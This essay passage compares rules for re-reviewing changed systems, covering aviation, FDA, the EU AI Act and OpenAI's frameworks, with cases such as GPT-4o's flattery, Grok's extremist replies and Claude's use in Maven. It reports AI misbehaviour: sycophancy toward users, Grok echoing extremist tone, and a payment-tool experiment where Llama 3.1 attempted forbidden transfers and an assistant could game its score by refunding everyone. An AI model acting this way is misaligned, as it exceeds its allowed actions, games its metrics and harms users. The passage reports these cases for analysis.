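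The harm also depended on a mission that users had added. OpenAI writes that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that would waste a programmer's time can be dangerous to someone who has decided to stop taking medication. This new use required no engineering change to ChatGPT, just as crews could run Patriot's computer for 100 hours without modifying it.

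### Old instructions in Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its Grok model as an account that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 the account posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI did not attribute this to any change in the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that the trouble began with an update to the surrounding software at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to the statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, the update was active for 16 hours. During that time deprecated code, meaning old code that programmers should no longer use, made Grok susceptible to the posts of other users, including extremist ones.

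Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions that xAI blamed. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging.

The instruction about tone was harmless when Grok answered a polite question. But when Grok replied to an extremist post, it had one instruction to match the post's tone and another that discouraged restraint. Grok's worst replies therefore depended on what other people had written, whereas retraining had given GPT-4o a new tendency that it carried into every conversation. Anyone who tested Grok's instructions only with ordinary posts could easily have missed the problem.

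xAI's causal account has better support than OpenAI's in one respect. The company says it found the responsible lines through *ablations*, tests in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. Removing a line from a prompt and running the model again takes very little time, whereas removing a reward signal means repeating part of the training. But outsiders would need xAI's code to repeat its tests.

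Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a different instruction, which xAI had added to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend. It told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. This line resembles the first of those that xAI later blamed, so both may have pushed Grok in the same direction. The timing slightly favours xAI's explanation, because the company noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, only hours after the software update, but the weekend's change could also have contributed.

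xAI also described the cause as independent of the language model. That is fair insofar as the company had changed the software around the model and not the model itself. But a model's training affects how it responds to an instruction to match an extremist's tone, and Czopek considers it likely that Grok's training played a role. A different model might have refused.

xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July, removed the old code and restructured the system. It also promised to publish the new system prompt. xAI had already been publishing instructions before the incident, and publication helps outsiders only if the published file contains everything the software sends to the model.

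Grok was in service, and nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that the company was trying to save money. xAI may not have intended to add an objective that night. The old code seems to have brought back the goal of being engaging, which suggests that an operator who retires a mission should also delete its instructions.

### Claude in the Maven system

Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose language model, and the Maven Smart System is military command and intelligence software that runs on technology from the data analytics company Palantir. The US military used them together in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. By that description, the combined system is not an autonomous weapon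 under the Department of Defense directive. But its automatic analysis of information influences which places people consider attacking.

Accounts differ on what Claude did. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

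The last figure may describe Maven as a whole. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which is nearly the same number. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven, according to senior officials, identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, reports that the US government acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had also used Grok, another general-purpose model, for the strikes. So even if a language model contributed to a particular error, it may not have been Claude.

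Commanders emphasised speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react". None of these accounts gives saving money as the reason for using Claude.

Adding Claude also proved hard to reverse. Hours before the attack, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it after a dispute with Anthropic. According to Olson, Claude was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months. OpenAI, by contrast, needed about a day to withdraw its update. An operator comparing an added mission with a separate system should probably consider how hard the addition would be to remove later, which depends on how many other things rely on it by then.

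### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council put the death toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there is no final count.

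Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. They ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

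If the experts are right about the point of impact, the mistake was in the choice of target, not the missile's guidance. Early US accounts agree. In March the Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list, and the New York Times reported that the military may have used outdated data. The school had once been inside the Guard's compound. According to Air Force Times, satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two by 2016 at the latest. By 2026 the school had its own website. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information.

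The part AI played is much less clear. In September IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline overstates the reported findings, which list reliance on Maven alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. O'Connor also mentions ignored warnings.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* disagreed. Semafor explains that the military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard's compound was a fixed site the military already knew about. The school could therefore have been on the list without AI selecting it.

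Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The reports of over-reliance could still be true, because people can trust a system too much even when it works as designed. A program that correctly processes an old record can still produce a wrong target, so somebody has to notice that the record is old. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

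The pace of the attack probably made checking harder. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many people worked at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets well before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies current military tasks.

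AI might also have prevented the strike. Semafor notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings revealed the school, so a program that compared the target list with public sources could well have found it. According to Lewis, militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians.

Officials have published nothing that would settle these questions. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described renewed pressure from Congress. In October, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), Bloomberg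 reported that senior Pentagon officials meant to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

Claude and Maven both existed before anyone combined them, so the case involves an added mission. But the published criticism concerns the military's reliance on Maven, and no public evidence shows that adding a military use to Claude contributed to the deaths in Minab.

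### What companies can tell and what they leave out

A company can describe things that outsiders cannot observe, such as which signals it added and what its testers reported before launch. Some of these details are more credible because they are embarrassing. OpenAI, for example, had little to gain by falsely saying that it had overruled its own experts.

The omissions are mostly figures and names. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals, the update's test scores or an estimate of how many conversations went wrong. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorised the release, what score a model needed to pass, and how the company had informed users who received the flattering answers. A company may find it easier to discuss a faulty signal or old code than a deadline or staff cut, and outsiders can seldom tell whether such pressures mattered.

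Companies also tend to write these accounts after the public has complained. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but one admitted failure does not mean the other releases were harmless. Crude flattery is easy to notice and share on social media. Georgetown Law reports experts' warnings that models may become sycophantic in ways that are harder to detect. Users might rate such a model highly for months without anyone writing a post-mortem.

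A developer may be unable to say what its model did inside another organisation's system. OpenAI and xAI could study their own products' replies, but Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike. The Pentagon presumably holds the records that could show whether it did.

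## Rules on when a changed system must be reviewed again

When an organisation changes a system that has already passed a safety review, someone has to decide whether the old approval still applies. OpenAI reviewed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before launch but missed the model's flattery. Boeing did not revise its safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Regulators and companies have written rules so that the people who want to make a change do not decide alone whether the old approval covers it.

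A rule on repeat reviews needs a trigger, which determines which changes reopen the approval, and a scope, which determines how much of the system reviewers then examine. A trigger based on the size of a change can miss a small edit with large effects, such as a higher limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Reviewers who examine only the new part can miss its effect on the old ones. But if every change required a full review, operators would spend much of their time on reviews and might put off useful repairs.

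### Aviation's Changed Product Rule

The FAA keeps amending its safety standards for aircraft. A new design must meet the latest standards, but a manufacturer that modifies an approved design can sometimes use older ones. The Changed Product Rule, two sections of the federal aviation regulations, sets out when this is allowed. The aim is to apply the latest requirements to changed products "to the greatest extent practicable", according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026).

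A change in design, power, thrust or weight is *substantial* if it is extensive enough to require "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" with the regulations. The manufacturer must then apply for a new type certificate (the FAA's approval of a design), and the whole aircraft must meet current standards. A smaller change is *significant* if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The changed areas and any areas they affect must then meet current standards, unless this would be impractical or add little to safety. If a change is not significant, the manufacturer can use older standards. Unaffected areas need reassessment only if the change is substantial.

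The FAA certified the 737 MAX under an amended certificate rather than a new one. The standards applied to it ranged in date from 1967, when the FAA first certified the 737, to 2012, when Boeing applied to certify the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule had worked for discrete changes. But the process did not adequately address cumulative effects, systems integration or human factors, and it did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft. Stricter enforcement of the rule would therefore not have fixed these problems.

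Panel members recommended a top-down approach, in which manufacturers evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its pilots and mechanics. They said the depth of the assessment should be proportional to the change's effect on the aircraft, so a new seat cover would need only a brief check, while software that can move the stabiliser would need a full analysis. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in the latest regulations and needs a redesign or a new certificate.

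### What has changed since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses the rule in section 117. The FAA set up a working group with foreign aviation authorities in 2021 and an advisory committee of aviation stakeholders in 2024. The FAA asked the committee for guidance on evaluating changes at the level of the whole aircraft, much as the panel had recommended.

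The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee sent its first 14 recommendations in December 2024. The FAA wanted more detail, so the committee produced its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), dated 8 July. The committee can only advise, and its addendum still treats the old wording of both sections as current law. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, a list of proposed rules, shows no amendment to them between early July and mid-September 2026. Nearly seven years after the panel reported, the reform consisted of a statute and a set of recommendations.

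The most useful recommendation is probably a procedure for finding affected areas, in which the manufacturer would sort every component, function and characteristic into one of four categories: directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined and unaffected. If an aircraft gets a new wing, the wing is directly affected. The part of the fuselage that holds the wing is indirectly affected, because the loads on it change. The fuselage further forward and aft is undetermined until engineers investigate, for example by measuring strain there in flight. If the readings match those of the old aircraft, that part is unaffected. If they differ, it is affected, and the engineers check the areas beyond it. Anything they cannot classify is treated as affected.

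This sorting might still have missed the angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX. A component is indirectly affected if the conditions it experiences change. The sensors worked in much the same conditions as before, but MCAS changed the consequences of a sensor failure. The committee covers such cases in a later step. For regulations about the safety of the whole aircraft, such as the one on failures of equipment and systems, the affected area would expand to everything that contributes to the same failure, including the sensors. Under the regulations on human factors, the area would also include the crew's workload in an emergency.

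The committee first wanted to limit this expansion to what was practical and proportionate. The international working group objected that engineers should determine what a change affects before anyone considers the cost, and the committee accepted this. A manufacturer that finds the work too burdensome would have to request an exception. Determining the effects first seems right, because an exception leaves a record that others can question, whereas an area left out at the start may never appear in the documents. For the same reason, a manufacturer could reuse old test data with enough safety margin, but the area would still count as affected.

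Another recommendation is that the FAA compare a changed aircraft with a designated reference design when deciding whether it needs a new certificate. This could limit gradual drift. If each of five successive versions replaces a random tenth of a design, no single step looks extensive, but only about 59 percent of the original remains. A newer version could become the reference only after the manufacturer had shown that the whole aircraft complied with the standards chosen for it.

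The FAA currently takes later revisions of the regulations into account when deciding whether a change is significant. The committee considers this subjective and proposes ending it, which would narrow one of the triggers for review. The international working group argues that a new standard, for example on cockpit alerts, can mean that the old assumptions are no longer valid.

### Triggers in other fields

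IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, requires engineers to carry out a change impact analysis before any modification. If the change affects safety, they must make "a return to an appropriate phase" of the development process and repeat the phases that follow. A coding error may take them back only to the coding phase, while a new hazard takes them back to the hazard analysis. The weak point is the impact analysis, because engineers who wrongly conclude that a change does not affect safety will not repeat any phases.

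The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) traces to November 2012, lists changed missions among the reasons for a new senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a modified weapon needs this review if its algorithms, "intended mission sets", operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ from those applicable to the previously approved weapon systems" and so fall outside the earlier approval. Making an existing weapon autonomous can also trigger a review. Senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

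This is the closest match to an added mission in any of these rules, but there are several ways to avoid the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can waive it "in cases of urgent military need" and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required a review of any weapon. The Department of Defense also exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed bases against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery at an air base could well qualify, so the Army might be able to add missile defence to such a system today without a senior review.

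Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change of doctrine could therefore give such a weapon a new role without any change to the machine.

The test for requiring a new review may change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgement over the use of force.

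The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission for a medical device it has cleared if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if there is a major change in its intended use. Developers may want to update AI software often enough to need many submissions, so since December 2022 US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency's guidance on these plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, recommends describing the planned changes, how they will be tested and their likely effects. A manufacturer could, for example, get permission to retrain a stroke-detection program on images from new scanners. But the guidance recommends that planned changes stay within the device's intended use, so a plan would not normally allow the manufacturer to extend the program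 to detect tumours.

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects compliance or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. A company that gives an existing low-risk system a high-risk purpose also takes on the legal duties of a provider, including the assessment. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

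The tests for repeat review of weapons, medical devices and high-risk AI all depend on the wording of the earlier approval. Missile defence falls within an approval for "air defence" but not within one for "intercepting aircraft". This gives operators who expect to add missions a reason to ask for broad wording, and reviewers a reason to insist on a narrow description.

### When AI companies reopen a review

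AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern a model's capabilities. The research group METR (2025) compared these policies and found that they commonly specify when evaluations must take place, such as before deployment, during training and after deployment. These times are tied to stages in the model's life, and a model can be given a new job at any stage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers changes in how people can use a model. It requires a review of any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. This includes an existing model with "significant new features" that make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable, so a new tool can reopen the review even if the model stays the same.

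However, the thresholds cover only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The possible harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This version of the framework is dated nine days before OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and sycophancy does not fall into any of the three areas.

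OpenAI tries to measure the most that an attacker could get out of a model with the best available supporting software, so the first evaluation should already cover many tools that someone might add later. That is a sensible reason not to repeat these tests for every new tool. But the tests measure only what a model can do, so they do not show how it will rank a new objective against its old ones or whether it will respect a spending limit.

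The framework's rule on fine-tuning has a similar gap. It normally requires no extra safety measures when OpenAI fine-tunes a model below the High capability threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, training Llama to write code made it refuse fewer harmful tasks but did not change its success rate on harmless coding tasks. A trigger based on capability would miss that kind of damage.

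OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, sets a lower bar for harm, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example because "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A new use can therefore trigger an update without any gain in capability. The wording does not mention integrations into a customer's systems, although these might count as a new use.

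OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models, but it skips this scheduled update if their capabilities have not materially changed. New uses could accumulate slowly over several of these checks without prompting an update.

In November 2026, OpenAI described a further set of reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, there are three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. For example, before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

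These reviews depend on who will use the model and what it will be able to reach. A model that moves from research to employee use can take more actions because it gains access to the internet and company systems. But a model that is already public has no further stage to enter, so a new tool or job would not lead to another stage review. OpenAI monitors most outside use, which might reveal a problem after the change.

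OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This could cover a new reward signal, but not a new line in a system prompt. OpenAI's triggers for review are also likely to change. It was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

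### An assistant that starts issuing refunds

Suppose a shop uses an assistant built on one of OpenAI's public models to answer customers' questions about orders. The shop then connects it to the payment system and lets it issue refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval.

| Rule | New review? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed Product Rule | No, because it covers only aircraft and their engines and propellers | Nothing in this example |
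| IEC 61508 | No, because the assistant is not part of a safety system | The same software also controls safety equipment |
| Pentagon directive | No, because the assistant is not a weapon | Nothing in this example |
| FDA rules | No, because the assistant is not a medical device | The assistant is part of a device, and the change could significantly affect its safety |
| EU AI Act | No, because shop refunds are not a high-risk use | A public authority has the assistant decide who receives welfare benefits |
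| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No, because refunds could not plausibly cause harm on the required scale | The new tool could help someone carry out a major cyberattack |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No, because the refunds do not materially increase a systemic risk | The new use adds to a risk of mass casualties or very large losses |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | No, because the model is already public | The shop waits for an unreleased model, which OpenAI must review before release |

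Even in the last case, OpenAI would review the model and not the shop's refund policy. The EU row shows that a tool's purpose can determine whether an assessment is required. A payment tool in a shop would not need one, but nearly the same tool in a welfare office could make the office responsible for one once the high-risk duties apply.

So none of these rules would require the shop to check the assistant again. Yet in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a payment tool led Llama 3.1 to attempt forbidden transfers, and an assistant scored on closing requests could raise its score by refunding everyone. The losses would usually be modest, which is a fair reason for regulators to leave the matter to the shop. A thousand wrongful refunds of $200 would cost $200,000, far below OpenAI's thresholds but perhaps enough to ruin a small business.

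The shop could borrow a rule from another field for when to review the assistant again. Under a test like the Pentagon's, giving refunds is a different mission from answering customers, unless the shop originally approved the assistant for "customer service" in general. An impact analysis like the one in IEC 61508 would start with the earlier checks that relied on the assistant being unable to pay anyone. For example, testers may have accepted that the assistant believed every story about a lost parcel because the worst result was an unnecessary apology, but with the refund tool, believing a false story would lose the shop money.

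The aviation committee's four categories could then set the scope of the review. The payment connection is directly affected. The instructions on complaints are indirectly affected, because a complaint can now end in a payment. The effect on the staff who handle disputes is undetermined, so the review would include them until the shop showed that their work would not change.

### The case for narrow triggers

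A full review of every change would delay urgent repairs. Patriot's corrected software reached Dhahran a day too late even without such a review. When OpenAI noticed that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it changed the system prompt the same night. If that edit had needed weeks of testing, users would have kept getting flattering answers unless the company had immediately restored the old model.

Whether a repair should wait for a full review depends on how likely the repair is to cause new harm. If a fault harms 10 people a day and the review would take 30 days, 300 people would be harmed during the wait. If a bad repair would harm 4,000 people before anyone noticed, the review is worth the delay only if the chance of a bad repair exceeds 300/4,000, or 7.5 percent. This assumes the review would catch every bad repair. If it would miss some, the chance of a bad repair would have to be higher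 to justify the delay.

Reviews also take staff, computing power and time. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that it accepts slower releases in return for more confidence. eWeek puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's safety monitoring during development at 20 percent. In aviation, the FAA proposed new certification standards in June 2026 partly to reduce the cost and time of certifying new and changed products, while keeping them at least as safe. If reviewers have to examine every trivial edit, they have less time for important changes. A manufacturer may also leave an old design alone if improving one part means proving the whole aircraft safe again.

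One compromise is to let operators make urgent changes before review if the changes only restrict the system. The shop could disconnect the refund tool or lower the limit immediately. These changes still need review afterwards, because a precaution can create a feature interaction, as the standby order for Patriot's launchers did before the loss of the F/A-18.

A plan like those the FDA approves would avoid repeated reviews of expected additions. The shop could let the assistant give refunds of up to $20 at first, and agree in advance to raise the limit to $200 if staff find errors in fewer than 1 percent of the first 5,000 refunds. Staff would also need to check refunds that customers did not complain about, since few people report being overpaid. The plan would not cover a later decision to let the assistant offer credit, which would need its own review.

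## Studies of which review methods find new interactions

When a shop adds a refund tool to its automated assistant, reviewers need a way to find out what the tool has changed. Engineers have several methods of *hazard analysis*, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. Many of these methods start from broken parts, but added missions often cause trouble when nothing is broken. In a meeting transcript from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an Electric Power Research Institute engineer named Torok described such cases in power plants. Every component did what it was supposed to do, but the system as a whole did the wrong thing.

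### Two ways to search for hazards

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers write down the function of each part of a system, the ways it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied it to a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. They rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the ratings to get a priority between 1 and 125. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The analyst considered an attacker imitating a sensor just as severe but very unlikely, so it scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15.

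*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson introduced in 2004, starts from commands instead of parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- The command comes in a situation where it causes harm.
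- It comes too early or too late.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they look for causes, which may include a broken part but also a controller working from wrong or missing information.

Suppose the survey drone flies home when its battery falls to 30 percent. The flight from the far end of its area takes 20 minutes and uses 1.2 percent of the battery per minute, or 24 percent. The operator then adds parcel deliveries. When the drone carries back a heavy parcel that a customer has refused, it uses 1.8 percent per minute and needs 36 percent to get home, so it runs out of power before it arrives.

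An FMEA of the new equipment would cover the parcel hook, which might jam or open too early, and might also cover a faulty battery sensor. But in this case the hook holds, the sensor is accurate and the drone turns back at exactly 30 percent. A careful analyst could still enter "turns back too late" as a failure of the return function, because FMEA can include software that behaves wrongly without breaking. However, nobody has changed that function, so an analyst who examines only the new parts would have no reason to look at it.

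In STPA, the analyst would consider when the command "fly home" could come too late. One answer is when the drone is carrying a heavy parcel, because the return software has no information about weight. Turning back at 42 percent when loaded would restore the old margin of 6 points. But an analyst who considers only wind and distance, and not weight, would miss the problem too.

### Comparisons on the same system

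*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared both methods with *fault tree analysis*, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The researchers divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and the researchers counted the students' software safety requirements.

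| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA took the longest but produced about 10 percent more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

The first row is less informative than it looks. The three shares add up to 100 percent, so they seem to be each method's share of everything the students wrote, not of a known set of hazards. A group could raise its share by listing more requirements, even unimportant ones. There are also only three results per method, because the 21 students worked in groups and each group submitted one joint list per task.

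Sulaman and colleagues reported the overlap between the hazards found with STPA and FMEA. One researcher had already analysed the collision avoidance system with STPA. A colleague with long industrial experience then applied FMEA to the same documents without reviewing the earlier results. The two analyses took roughly the same time. The first researcher matched the hazards from the two analyses and sorted them by type, and the second checked his work.

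| Found by | Hazards | Of these, interactions between components |
|---|---|---|
| STPA only | 11 | 2 |
| Both methods | 11 | 3 |
| FMEA only | 8 | 0 |

These numbers come from the paper's detailed list. Its summary diagram instead shows 13 shared hazards and 9 found only with STPA, apparently because two of the shared STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods gave similar results, and the totals support this. STPA found 22 of the 30 hazards and FMEA found 19. The interactions in the last column matter most for added missions, and STPA found all five while FMEA found three. But five is very few, and with one analyst per method, the difference could be due to the analysts. STPA also gave more detailed causes, particularly for delayed or missing signals. Neither analyst found any hazards from human error, perhaps because drivers interact little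 with this system.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. FMEA found 19 hazards, including 11 of the 22 that STPA found. If FMEA found half of all hazards, there would be about 38 in total, 8 of them on neither list. This assumes that the analysts worked independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both analysts are likely to miss the hard ones, so the true number is probably higher. Using both methods therefore seems better than choosing one, though it takes twice the time.

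Other comparisons have favoured STPA more clearly. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours it over functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider how each function could fail. Sulaman and colleagues describe a comparison in which STPA, applied to an air traffic procedure, produced 19 safety requirements missing from two official analyses. But they point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

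### Blind tests and hindsight

An analyst who already knows how an accident happened can find the cause with almost any method. After the 737 MAX crashes, it is easy to write "MCAS pushes the nose down when the sensor reading is false" in an STPA table, or "sensor gives false reading" in an FMEA, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have written either entry in 2016. In a blind test, by contrast, analysts get the design but are not told about the accident.

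The Electric Power Research Institute ran such a study on an emergency cooling system at a nuclear plant. The system uses steam to drive a turbine, which pumps water into the reactor, and a controller adjusts a valve to regulate the flow. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the study's aim as finding out which of several methods could identify a real accident involving the system. No component had failed in that accident.

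Thomas (2018) reports in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* that STPA identified the problem. The analysts had marked any command to open the valve further as hazardous if the turbine was already running too fast. They listed a late "enable" signal to the controller as one possible cause, which could happen if, for example, a switch on another valve was badly set. A search for broken parts could easily miss a late signal between working parts.

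This is the most direct evidence that STPA can find an unknown interaction, but it concerns a single event. The analysts listed more than a dozen possible causes related to feedback for that one command, and a long list is more likely to include the right one. Thomas, who also co-wrote the STPA handbook, does not report how many of the other causes were false leads or how the other methods did.

The same expert later taught STPA to 59 staff at the nuclear regulator. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports that they found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This is encouraging, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of flaws they missed. The staff worried that the results depend on the analysts' competence, and that the regulator had no criteria for judging it. Gaining experience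 also takes time, and the NRC planned five months of weekly meetings for one later case study on a reactor protection system.

Kim recounts an example from the US missile defence system. After standard hazard analyses, two people spent three months applying STPA and found so many flaws that the military delayed deployment by six months to fix them. The two analysts were not explaining a known accident, so hindsight is less of a concern. But they might also have found flaws by spending those three months repeating the older methods, and a fair comparison would need another team to do that.

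Researchers could run a better test by adding a function to a system and planting known interactions. Separate teams would analyse the system with different methods, and the researchers would count the interactions each team found and missed, along with its false alarms. The small e-mail system with ten known unwanted interactions would be an easy place to start. With only ten to find, one method could easily find seven and another five by chance, so the test would need several teams per method.

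### Hazard analysis for systems that contain AI

Two proposals from December 2025 adapt these methods to AI. In one of them, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) add AI-specific prompts to STPA for each part of a control loop. They stress that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They have not yet fully covered systems with several AI agents, where added functions could interact in many more ways.

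Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, stay closer to FMEA but examine exchanges between people and machines instead of parts. In their example, an airport adds an AI that recommends landing sequences to its air traffic control system. For each exchange, analysts consider questions such as how much the output changes after a small change in the input. The recommended sequence might keep changing, or controllers might need too long to understand it. They might then ignore the AI, or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

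A 2023 incident inspired this example. A busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. The example shows how the method works, but not whether it would find a problem that nobody had in mind.

Reviewers can also examine the argument that a system is safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments about autonomous systems, including one for later changes. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. For the drone, the claim might be that it always keeps enough charge to get home, and a defeater would be that it carried no parcels in any of the test flights. This is a sensible way to expose old assumptions, as long as someone has written the claim down.

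The three groups support their approaches with reasoning and examples. None of them tested its approach on interactions that the analysts did not know about.

### Testing combinations

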